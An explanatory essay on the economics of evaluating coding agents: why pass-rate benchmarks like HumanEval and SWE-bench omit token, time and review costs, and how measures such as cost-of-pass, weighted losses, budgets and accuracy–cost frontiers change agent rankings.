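# Why static coding benchmarks miss the economic costs of software engineering: compute, time and strategic trade-offs

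## What coding benchmarks score and which costs they leave out

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of grading the answers. Companies that build language models publish benchmark results to show progress, and customers read them when choosing a model. The result is usually a single number called the pass rate, which is the share of tasks for which the finished code passes a set of tests. A benchmark that grades only the final code is called a static benchmark. Critics object that the pass rate leaves out how much computing, time and coordination the work took, and doesn't show whether a system would spend a limited budget well.

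### How tests become a score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern with HumanEval, a collection of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result against unit tests, which call the function with known inputs and check the outputs. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests, which the model does not see. Many earlier evaluations had compared generated code with a reference text, which penalises a correct program that looks different from the reference.

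A language model that gets the same question twice will often give two different answers, so the score depends on how many tries it has. The measure pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts passes the tests. Running exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore generated a larger number *n* of attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the *c* correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

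$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

The pass@*k* formula leaves out the cost of the attempts, although *k* of them cost roughly *k* times as much as one. Codex, the model in the 2021 paper (OpenAI later reused the name for a product), solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100, or 2.4 times as many problems for about 100 times as much generated code. The higher figure also assumes someone can tell which of the 100 answers is right. Chen and colleagues describe pass@*k* as the best of *k* samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when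 the researchers used the tests to pick from 100 attempts, and 44.5% when they took the answer to which the model had given the highest average probability. A buyer who has no tests pays for all 100 attempts and gets a success rate something like the lower figure.

HumanEval's problems take a few lines of code to solve. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from real software projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that touched the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. The model gets the issue text and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to produce an edit. The human fixes averaged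 33 lines.

SWE-bench grades the edit by running two groups of hidden tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the edit solves the problem. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so these tests check whether the edit broke anything. An issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the resolve rate is the percentage of issues resolved.

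The best model in 2023 resolved 1.96% of the issues in SWE-bench. Most later results come from SWE-bench Verified, which Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe as 500 human-validated tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI put the best score on Verified at 80.9% and explained why it had stopped using the benchmark. It had audited problems that models often failed, and in at least 59.4% of them the tests rejected working solutions. Pass rates can therefore be wrong about correctness, and even with perfect tests they would still leave out costs.

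Jimenez and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the SWE-bench tasks, citing budget constraints, and they offered a 300-task subset partly because a full evaluation takes so much time and money. The benchmark's score leaves out these costs, even though they limited which experiments the researchers could run.

Suppose two systems fix the same bug. One takes four minutes and 40 cents. The other takes three hours and $30, with six copies of a model passing messages to one another and a developer stepping in twice to untangle their edits. A benchmark that checks only whether the bug is fixed gives each system one point. It leaves out the inference cost (the money or computing spent on running the model), the delivery time (from receiving the task to having usable code) and the coordination overhead (the tokens, time and human attention that go into dividing the work and putting it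 back together).

### Models, agents and harnesses

A model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. A coding agent is a model working in a loop with software that does those things for it. This software is usually called the harness, though many papers call it a "scaffold". *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, defines an agent as a published scaffold paired with a model. The scaffold fixes the tools, the instructions and the loop, and calls the model at each step. OpenAI uses "harness" in the same sense for its Codex agent. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning, while the harness executes commands, collects their output, manages permissions and decides when the loop is finished.

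Gorinova and colleagues add an outer layer, the "system harness", which turns larger goals into tasks and assigns them to one or more agents. They conclude that a benchmark score belongs to the whole combination of the model and the layers around it, though people usually quote it as if it belonged to the model alone. Cost also depends on the whole combination. With any given model, a harness that reads ten files before each edit costs more to run than one that reads two.

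### How a bill for tokens is built

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. They charge less for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

Despite those prices, output often doesn't make up most of an agent's bill, because the model keeps no memory between calls. After each command, the harness appends the result to the conversation and sends the updated history back, as ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop* describes, so the model processes the opening instructions again at every step. The total input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

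Providers soften this with caching. The provider stores the part of the conversation it has already processed and charges much less to reuse it. On Opus 5.5, writing to the cache costs $5 per million tokens and reading from it costs $0.20. The bill is then a sum of four products:

$$\text{bill} = p_{\text{in}}T_{\text{uncached}} + p_{\text{write}}T_{\text{write}} + p_{\text{read}}T_{\text{read}} + p_{\text{out}}T_{\text{out}}$$

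where each *T* is a number of tokens and each *p* the price of that kind of token. As an illustration, take an invented session of 30 steps. It starts from 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model wrote 500. By the last call the history is only 68,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1.17 million.

| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
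|---|---|---|---|
| Input on first reading | 68,000 | $0.27 | $0.34 |
| Input on later readings | 1,102,000 | $4.41 | $0.22 |
| Output | 15,000 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Total | | $4.98 | $0.86 |

The same work costs nearly six times as much without the cache, so two papers may report different costs per task only because one counted cached tokens at full price. Real agents can have as large an imbalance between input and output as the invented one. In one pairing of harness and model that Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues measured in 2025, the OpenHands harness sent the model 335,000 tokens per issue and got back 17,000. The cheaper kind of cache entry expires after five minutes, so a ten-minute wait for a test suite may mean paying for the write again.

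Anthropic charges more for faster output. Opus 5.5 output costs $10 per million tokens for customers who can wait for batch processing, $20 at normal speed and $40 in a fast mode. For its top model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price. A static benchmark gives the same code the same score at any of these speeds.

Bain & Co. found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while companies' token consumption grew by 450%, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*. These figures imply that companies' spending on tokens rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

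Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that rising use of coding tools, especially Claude Code, had exhausted the company's full-year AI budget a few months into 2026. This shows that Uber forecast its usage badly, but not that the money was wasted. In May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said of the connection between this use and useful features for customers that "that link is not there yet", as Fortune (2026) reported, and he talked of trading token costs against headcount, according to IET. By August, Rogelberg reports, Uber had lowered its cost per token with better caching, a different default model setting and a display that shows engineers what they spend, though Naga did not say whether total use had fallen. Flat fees, which hid such costs from users, are also being phased out. GitHub (2026) moved its Copilot assistant to billing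 by token on June 1, explaining that a quick question and a multi-hour autonomous session could previously cost the user the same. Other figures deserve more caution. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that AI coding costs will overtake the average developer's salary by 2028, but its press release gives neither a method nor a dollar amount. The claim that an agent's task uses 10 to 50 times as many tokens as a chat prompt appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in sponsored content produced by HPE, which sells hardware for running models in-house, as Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) discloses.

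### The argument and its three claims

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the broadest form of this complaint in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, which introduced USACOArena, a programming contest in which agents spend credits on what they do. They write that existing benchmarks evaluate models in a "temporal vacuum", which leaves "compute cost, temporal efficiency, and strategic trade-offs completely unevaluated". They worry most about swarms, groups of agents working on one job in parallel. A static benchmark would record a success when a swarm solved a task, even if the swarm wasted large amounts of computing or lost its advantage to coordination.

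Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025) had made a narrower case about SWE-bench some months earlier, in *SWE-Effi*. They say that its leaderboard rests on an implicit assumption of unlimited resources, and they ask, "Is a 1% improvement in resolve rate worth a 5x increase in cost?" In November 2026, *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* still described the literature on coding agents as "treating inference cost as an afterthought".

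Benchmarks often cap resources, but a cap is a very coarse measure of how much an agent uses. *TensorBench*, for instance, stops every agent after two hours per task, and an agent that finishes in five minutes gets the same credit as one that finishes in 119 minutes.

Fan and colleagues clearly expect the answer "no" to their question, but that answer isn't obviously right. Suppose the cheaper system costs $1 per task, and the more expensive one costs $5 and solves one more task out of 100. That additional solution costs $400, which is too much for correcting a misspelt error message but worthwhile for fixing a bug that would otherwise take an engineer a week. Pass rate and cost together can't determine which system is the better choice without an estimate of what a solution is worth.

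The argument contains three claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others. The simplest is that systems with similar scores differ widely in cost. Judging whether two scores are similar requires knowing how much a score varies when the same agent repeats the same tasks. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one agent scored 78.0%, 71.5% and 76.0% in three identical runs on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so a one-point gap between two systems on a test of that size means very little. Its cost was steadier, between 44 and 48 cents per task. Another agent in the study matched its average score of about 75% and cost roughly 18% more, which is not a wide difference. The spread is larger on *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work on code, where Claude Opus 5.5 had the best pass rate, 67.1%, at $1.85 per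 run, while GPT-6 Astra scored lower and cost $3.87.

A large difference in cost does not always change which system a team should choose. On *CWE-bench*, the cheapest serious contender, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed 57.6% of the time at $0.04 per run. Opus 5.5 scored 9.5 points higher but cost about 46 times as much. At an extra $1.81 per run, each additional solution costs about $19. Any team that values a solved task at more than $19 should therefore pick Opus 5.5, as it would have done from the pass rate alone. Including the cost of noticing and cleaning up failed attempts would favour Opus 5.5 further. A team with thousands of trivial tasks, each worth less than the extra cost, should pick DeepSeek instead. Any test of whether cost changes the choice therefore has to state how much a solved task is worth.

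The remaining claim is that agents manage a limited budget badly. An agent with a fixed allowance has to decide whether to run another test, abandon an approach or submit what it has, and Zhou and colleagues conclude from their contest that neither single agents nor swarms do this well. Ordinary benchmark runs are weak evidence for the claim, since an agent that wasn't told about a budget had no reason to save. A low score under a budget isn't enough either, because the agent may have run out of money on problems that were too hard for it whatever its budget, rather than through wasteful spending. To demonstrate bad management, an experimenter has to show that the same agent would have scored higher by spending the same allowance differently.

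## How to combine correctness, money and time in one measure

To compare a cheap agent that often fails with an expensive one that rarely does, we need to express failures and dollars in the same unit. There are several ways to do this, and the choice of unit can change which agent ranks higher.

### The price of one correct solution

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, started from what a buyer would spend on average to get one correct solution. They took the idea from the economics of production and treated a language model as a producer that turns out some defective units. Let *C* be the average cost of one attempt at a problem and *R* the probability that an attempt is correct. A buyer who keeps trying until something works always pays for the first attempt, pays for a second with probability 1 − *R*, for a third with probability (1 − *R*)², and so on. The expected spending,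 which they call the cost-of-pass, is

$$\text{cost-of-pass} = C\left[1 + (1-R) + (1-R)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{C}{R}$$

An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $4. The cost-of-pass is infinite for an agent that never succeeds.

The derivation relies on two assumptions that are not quite true of programming. One is that an attempt has the same chance of success however many have failed before it. The other is that the buyer can tell a correct answer from a wrong one for free.

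Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object to the assumption about repeated attempts. A model with a 50% pass rate does not have a 50% chance on every question. At the extreme, it might get half of them right every time and the other half wrong every time, and retrying would then waste money. This is a sound objection to dividing by a benchmark-wide pass rate, but it applies less to Erol and colleagues' procedure, because they estimated *R* separately for each problem by running every model on it eight times. Eight is a small sample, though. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts, which would make the estimated cost of solving that problem infinite.

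When each problem has its own cost-of-pass, the evaluator has to choose how to average them. Suppose an attempt costs $1 on each of two tasks, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Their costs-of-pass are $1.11 and $10, which average $5.56. Dividing the average cost ($1) by the average success rate (0.5) gives $2 instead. The $2 figure is the average cost per solution if you try each task once and drop the failures. If you need both tasks done, you pay $11.11 on average, or $5.56 per task.

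The $2 figure is therefore a bad guide for anyone who plans to retry. Nine out of ten first-round failures come from the hard task, so a second attempt at whatever failed succeeds only 18% of the time, compared with 50% in the first round. Measurements of time have the same problem. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which AI assistance lengthens work by 20.9% when measured by the mean of the ratios, but shortens it by 10.4% when measured by the ratio of the means. Lijo recommends the ratio of means for working time because a manager wants to know how total hours changed.

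A mean of ratios also becomes infinite if even one task is unsolvable. Erol and colleagues avoid this by adding a human expert, whom they assume to be nearly always right, to the options for each problem and counting only the cheapest option. If an expert would do either of the two tasks for $6, the hard one costs $6 instead of $10 and the average falls to $3.56. The result then depends partly on the expert's fee. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they estimated the fee at about $58 (35 minutes at $100 an hour). When they substituted Indian rates of $23 to $29, cheap models did slightly better because failures cost less to fix.

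### When somebody has to check the answer

If checking is free, guessing can be a very good strategy. Erol and colleagues showed this with their own measure, cost-of-pass, by having a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, pick answers at random on GPQA-Diamond. With four options per question, it was right a quarter of the time, and its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002. The best real entry, OpenAI's o1 backed up by the human expert, had a cost-of-pass of $8.07. Charging even $1 per check would raise the cost-of-pass for guessing to about $4, and a realistic fee for checking graduate-level science would make guessing useless.

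Checking matters just as much between two competent agents. Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time at $4 an attempt and agent B succeeds 70% of the time at $1. B wins easily on cost-of-pass, at $1.43 against $5.00. Now let a person review each attempt at a cost of *h*:

$$\text{cost-of-pass with review} = \frac{C + h}{R}$$

B needs more attempts per solution than A (1.43 on average, against 1.25), so it also needs more reviews. At *h* = $20, the price of twenty minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour, both agents cost $30 per correct solution. At higher values of *h*, A is cheaper.

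The ranking of real agents can change at a much lower price. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* reports cost-of-pass, calculated as a ratio of means, for four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One is Claude Code, and the other three pair different models with Mini-SWE-Agent, an open-source harness that works through shell commands. The last column below adds a hypothetical $5 review cost to each attempt.

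| Agent | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost-of-pass | Cost-of-pass with $5 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | $0.520 | $0.68 | $7.20 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 74.3% | $0.554 | $0.75 | $7.47 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | 72.7% | $0.365 | $0.50 | $7.38 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 65.7% | $0.102 | $0.16 | $7.77 |

Qwen-3.5 Plus costs less than a quarter as much per solution as Claude Code before review, but is the most expensive of the four once review is included. Claude Code becomes the cheapest when a review costs more than about $2.45, or two and a half minutes of that developer's time. The order of the top three is uncertain because identical runs of one agent on 200 tasks differed by as much as 6.5 points. The 11-point gap between Claude Code and Qwen is less likely to be due to chance.

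A single figure for *h* is itself a simplification, because a sensible reviewer spends longer on work that is more likely to be wrong. Lijo models checking as a search in which the time to find a defect, if there is one, follows an exponential distribution with mean *κ*. If a fraction *q* of drafts are defective, the best checking time is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - r}$$

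where *c* is the time an escaped defect costs later, *r* the time to repair one on the spot, and *q*† the error rate below which checking isn't worth the trouble. With Lijo's illustrative values (*κ* = 5 minutes, *c* = 600, *r* = 10), *q*† is 0.85%. The reviewer should then spend about 16 minutes on each of A's drafts and 18 on each of B's. Cutting an agent's error rate tenfold saves only 11.5 minutes of checking per draft.

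In the same model, as long as checking is worthwhile, a well-informed reviewer lets defects through at the rate *q*† however good the agent is, so a better agent speeds up the work without reducing the defect rate. The logarithm depends on the exponential assumption, and Lijo finds that it fails for other detection curves. The finding that misplaced trust makes work faster and worse is more robust. In an experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when given the true rate.

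Tests are cheaper than reviewers, and an agent can retry until its code passes them, but tests sometimes pass wrong code. Suppose each attempt costs *C* in computing, and is correct with probability *s* and wrong but passing with probability *f*. The first program to pass is then correct with probability *s*/(*s* + *f*), and spending more on retries doesn't raise that probability. The computing cost per correct program is *C*/*s*, which doesn't depend on *f*. With *C* = $1, *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, a buyer pays $1.67 per correct program and gets, on average, one faulty program for every six correct ones. If each faulty program does $100 of damage, that adds $16.67 to the cost of each correct one.

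Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on HumanEval. They let models of the time retry until they passed the ordinary tests, then graded the results with a much larger hidden set. Weaker models passed the ordinary tests with wrong code more often, and some did so often enough that even unlimited retries could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. They then gave one point for correct code, subtracted between zero and eight points for wrong code that had passed, and looked for the best number of attempts. Once wrong code carried a penalty, the best number was often five or fewer, even if compute was free, and it was zero for a weak model facing a heavy penalty. The number was low because the tasks that need many attempts are usually hard ones, on which a pass is more likely to be false.

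### Handing the failures to a person

Most teams don't retry for ever. They let the agent try once, look at the result, and have a person do the task if it is no good. If the person's work costs *H*, the expected cost of a finished task is

$$E = C + h + (1-R)H$$

For agent A this comes to 4 + *h* + 0.2*H*, and for agent B to 1 + *h* + 0.3*H*. Each agent gets one review, so the price of reviewing, *h*, does not affect which agent is cheaper. A is cheaper when *H* is above $30. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses a formula of the same form to compare models with professionals.

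A team can also use the formula to decide whether to try an agent at all. Trying the agent first is cheaper than going straight to the person if *E* is less than *H*, which rearranges to (*C* + *h*)/*R* < *H*. The left side is the cost-of-pass with review, so even for a team that never retries, the agent is worth trying when the person would cost more than that.

The same rule covers a second attempt if *R* is the chance of success after one failure. In the example of the two $1 tasks, suppose a person would do either for $4. A first attempt is worth making because the cost-of-pass is $2. After a failure, the chance drops to 18%, the cost-of-pass rises above $5, and the person should take over. A team that still divided $1 by the original 50% would keep paying for retries.

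A rejection can lead to both human rework and a new attempt by the agent, and a model that counts only one of these would understate the cost of failure. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software projects that use agents, calculates the cost of review as the number of checkpoints times their length times the reviewer's full hourly cost. It then adds expected rework, which is the probability of a rejection times the human effort that follows, and counts the tokens for the agent's new attempt separately.

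### The price of delay

Time can be added to the sum as a price per hour of waiting. Zellinger and Thomson give two examples of how widely that price varies. A hospital that uses a model to write up medical notes might pay $1 to save a minute (a wage of $60 an hour) and well over $100 to avoid a mistake. For an online shop's search box, a mistake might cost $1, but an extra tenth of a second drives customers away. With a coding agent, an hour's delay costs a full hour's wage if a developer sits watching, but next to nothing if the agent runs overnight.

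Whether to run attempts in parallel or in sequence depends on the price of an hour of delay. Suppose an attempt costs $2, takes an hour and succeeds half the time. Three parallel attempts cost $6 and take one hour. A team that runs up to three in sequence and stops at the first success needs 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 attempts on average, which cost $3.50 and take 1.75 hours. Both plans succeed 87.5% of the time. The parallel plan costs $2.50 more on average and saves three quarters of an hour, so it is worth it when an hour of delay costs more than about $3.33.

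The threshold of $3.33 per hour of delay is far below a developer's wage, so on these numbers anyone who has to wait should run the attempts in parallel. Review costs can raise the threshold, depending on how the reviewer works. A reviewer who reads the three results one at a time and stops at the first good one does 1.75 reviews on average, the same as in the sequential plan, so the threshold stays at $3.33. But if the reviewer reads all three to pick the best, at $20 a review, the parallel plan is worthwhile only if an hour of delay costs more than about $37.

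Engineers faced this choice long before coding agents existed. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) models a designer who must find the one good design among many, paying a fixed sum for each test and another for each round of waiting. It is better to test designs one at a time when tests are expensive, and in parallel when they are slow. In between, the best plan is to test in batches, starting with the most promising candidates, and the number of batches grows roughly with the square root of the number of candidates.

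Loch and colleagues argue for working in sequence because each test can inform the next. A coding agent's failed attempt may leave behind an error message or rule out a theory about the bug. If that raises the chance of success from 50% to 70% on later attempts, the sequential plan in the example succeeds 95.5% of the time, for $3.30 and 1.65 hours on average. The parallel plan stays at 87.5%. Their model offers no firm guidance on tests that give wrong results, as software tests often do. The working paper concludes that imperfect tests make parallel work more attractive, but the abstract of the 2001 journal version of *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* states that they make it less attractive.

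Average waiting time doesn't capture all the harm of delay. A quarter of the sequential runs in the example take the full three hours, which is too late if a release goes out in two. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), a study of when to stop querying models and tools, accounts for this with a convex penalty, so each further hour of waiting adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. Cost-of-pass doesn't include such a penalty, and Erol and colleagues acknowledge that two systems with the same expected cost can carry very different risks.

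Putting a price on time can also make methods that look wasteful in dollars worthwhile. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, in which a model answers the same question three or four times and the most common answer is used. It didn't lower the best available cost-of-pass on any of their six datasets. But they note that it could look very effective if waiting were the main expense, since the model can generate the answers in parallel.

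### Weighted sums, budgets and frontiers

Zellinger and Thomson put everything into one weighted sum. Leaving out a term they include for questions that a system declines to answer, the expected loss per task is

$$\text{loss} = C + \lambda_L L + \lambda_E(1-R)$$

where *L* is the time taken, *λ*_L the price of delay and *λ*_E the price of an error. With delay free, agent A beats agent B when an error costs more than $30. This is the same figure as for human redo, because having a person redo the task is one way of paying for an error. If A also takes an hour longer and an hour costs $10, the figure rises to $130.

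Zellinger and Thomson tried the method on hard competition mathematics. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as ordinary models and took up to ten times as long. On average they were still the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.20. If a person needs five minutes to redo a question, a mistake costs more than that at any wage above about $2 an hour. When each minute of delay was priced at $10, reasoning models became the better choice only once a mistake cost $100. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually take the most powerful model available. Their reasoning depends on answers that cost between one and ten cents each, so it doesn't necessarily apply to agents that spend several dollars and several hours on a task.

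A score can instead be the most that a system achieves within a budget, as in USACOArena and other contests with a spending limit. If the queue of similar tasks is endless, cost-of-pass gives the right ranking. With $400, agent A solves 80 tasks and agent B, which has the lower cost-of-pass, solves 280. If the queue holds only 100 tasks, A solves 80 for $400 and B solves 70 for $100. A's ten additional solutions cost $30 each, and the team has to decide whether they are worth it. B could also spend $30 on retrying its 30 failures. If those retries were independent and checking were free, it would solve 21 more and overtake A for about a third of A's spending. On real tasks, where failures tend to repeat, it would gain less.

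The winner under a fixed budget can depend on the budget's size. At $100 for the 100 tasks, A can afford only 25 attempts and solves 20 tasks, while B solves 70. One remedy is to score systems over a range of budgets and take the area under the resulting curve, as Fan and colleagues do for SWE-bench. Zellinger and Thomson dislike budgets for another reason. They suspect that researchers borrowed the use of budgets from the IT industry, which sets fixed targets for response time and cost, and that budgets will matter less when AI systems earn money instead of being an expense. Uber's overspent AI budget suggests that, for now, many companies still think in budgets.

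Setting a budget implicitly puts a price on errors. If raising the budget by one dollar would prevent a hundredth of an error, a team that keeps to the budget is acting as if an error costs no more than $100.

The third form of score requires neither prices nor limits. An accuracy–cost frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of systems that no cheaper system matches or beats on accuracy. Of the four agents in the table, Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 is not on the frontier, because Claude Code is both cheaper and more accurate. The other three are on the frontier, which offers no way to choose among them. Adding delivery time and human attention as dimensions makes this worse, because a system then stays on the frontier if it beats each rival on at least one dimension.

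Putting a dollar value on a solved task effectively narrows the three systems on the frontier to two. Qwen-3.5 Plus is the best choice if a solution is worth less than about $3.76, and Claude Code is best if it is worth more than about $3.88. MiniMax-M3 is best only between those values. Most real bug fixes would be worth more than either amount.

Zellinger and Thomson prove that varying the prices in a weighted sum finds the whole frontier, provided that every set of prices leads to the same choice as some set of limits, and vice versa. Where that condition fails, a weighted sum can miss systems that lie in a dent in the frontier. No set of prices will select such a system, even though no other system beats it on both accuracy and cost. They argue that these dents hardly matter for language models, because a team can randomly split its tasks between two systems and get any average between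 the two. This works for a team with a large stream of tasks, but not for a developer with one bug to fix, because the average only holds over many tasks.

### Who sets the prices

A weighted sum is open to objection because someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine which agent ranks first. Agent B ranks first if the benchmark prices an error at $20, but agent A does if the price is $40. Neither price is wrong in general. Using the pass rate alone also implies a choice of weights, since it gives money and time zero weight, which hardly any buyer would accept.

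Zellinger and Thomson vary the weights and publish a table of which system is best at each combination of prices. They find that the best system often stays the same over a wide range, in which case nobody needs to know the exact prices. Where it changes, a buyer can see from the table which price to estimate carefully.

Lijo reports the break-even weight for a defect, at which the decision to use a tool changes, instead of choosing a weight. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three additional defects per hundred tasks, the break-even weight is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes per defect. The tool is therefore worth using only for teams whose defects take less than ten hours each to clean up. Health economists have long used this method, reporting what a treatment costs per unit of health gained and leaving the threshold to whoever pays. Lijo also reports minutes and dollars separately,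 because the dollar value of a minute depends on whose time it is.

The least aggregated proposal comes from Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, who would record five resources separately:

- tokens
- compute, for builds, tests, simulations and running the agent
- tools, such as databases and outside services
- wall-clock time, from start to delivery
- human attention, which includes clarifying the task, reviewing, integrating the result, handling exceptions and taking responsibility for it

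They would divide these totals by the number of accepted changes, meaning those formally added to the project, and also report the cost of rejected work. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 100 proposed changes and accept 70, they spend 14.3 minutes per accepted change, because the 30 rejected ones took time too. In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) similarly asks for cost and delay alongside success rates, and names retries and growing conversation histories as costs that evaluations tend to obscure.

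Wang and Liu allow combining the five quantities into one number only when a particular project has assigned its own values to them. This rule is sensible for a public benchmark because its readers have very different wages and deadlines. It is also hard to apply, since most benchmark runs involve no reviewer whose time could be counted, and Wang and Liu offer definitions without measurements. They also warn against using their ratios to compare different projects, because an accepted change can be anything from a corrected label to a new payment system.

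## What happens when existing benchmark runs are scored for cost and time

An agent's benchmark run usually leaves a log of every call to the model, with the number of tokens read and written. Anyone with the logs can later calculate the run's cost, even if the official score omits it. Researchers have compared agents this way since 2024, and their results provide evidence on whether systems with similar scores differ widely in cost.

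*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) compared several elaborate agents that had top scores on HumanEval with very simple methods. One method called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests that came with the problem. Another started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure. The simple methods matched the elaborate agents' accuracy, and among systems of similar accuracy the cost differed by a factor of nearly 100. The result may not carry over to bugs in a large codebase, where most of the work is finding the fault.

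### Five harnesses on fifty issues

Fan and colleagues did the comparison on real codebases, running all 15 pairings of five harnesses and three models on the same 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B) were cheap models from 2024 and 2025, far weaker than current ones. Two of the harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-Agent, let the model decide what to do at each step. The other three, AutoCodeRover, Agentless and Agentless-Mini, take the model through a fixed procedure of finding the faulty code and writing patches for it.

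Time is hard to compare between models that run on different companies' servers, because a slow network or a busy data centre can delay an answer. Fan and colleagues therefore replaced the measured time of each call with a prediction. They fitted a linear regression to the logs of 515,041 calls, taking GPT-4o-mini as the standard:

$$\text{seconds per call} = 1.457 + 0.0000427\,T_{\text{in}} + 0.0050\,T_{\text{out}}$$

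The formula explains 79% of the variation in calls held back for checking. An output token takes about 117 times as long as an input token but costs only five times as much on Anthropic's price list. An agent that reads a lot and writes little can therefore be quick but expensive. A drawback of standardising is that it treats every model as if it ran at GPT-4o-mini's speed, so the results compare how much the systems read and write, not how long a customer would have waited.

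To score a system, Fan and colleagues plotted the share of issues it had resolved within each budget, up to a cap, and took the area under the curve. The caps were 2 million tokens, $1, 30 minutes of inference time and 30 minutes of CPU time, which is the time the harness spends on local work such as running tests. An issue resolved at cost *c* lifts the curve from *c* up to the cap *B*, so with *N* issues the score is

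$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{resolved},\; c_i < B}\left(1 - \frac{c_i}{B}\right)$$

An issue resolved without using any of the cap counts in full, and one that uses half the cap counts half. The sum leaves out failed attempts, which cost-of-pass counts. Leaving them out is a serious gap in a measure of efficiency, because an agent that uses 2 million tokens on every failure gets the same score as an otherwise identical agent that gives up at once.

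The results with Qwen3-32B, the strongest of the three models, were as follows (all in percent):

| Harness | Resolve rate | Token score | Dollar score | Inference-time score | CPU-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 38 | 37.1 | 37.0 | 33.1 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands | 34 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 30.7 | 32.7 |
| SWE-Agent | 28 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 27.7 |
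| Agentless-Mini | 28 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 27.2 | 28.0 |

Agentless resolved the most issues and scored best on tokens and dollar cost, but AutoCodeRover scored best on both measures of time. By default, Agentless writes many candidate patches and runs tests on them, which took 728 seconds of CPU time per issue, compared with 35 for AutoCodeRover.

AutoCodeRover's lead on inference time is doubtful, however. Agentless averaged 151 seconds of inference on the issues it resolved, and AutoCodeRover averaged 51. With a 30-minute cap, the formula gives Agentless a score of about 44 and AutoCodeRover about 37, which would put Agentless ahead. The same calculation reproduces both harnesses' published token and CPU-time scores to within half a point. This supports AutoCodeRover's lead on CPU time, but it also suggests that the published inference-time scores probably use a different cap or a different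 measure of time. AutoCodeRover would lead on inference time only with a cap below about nine minutes.

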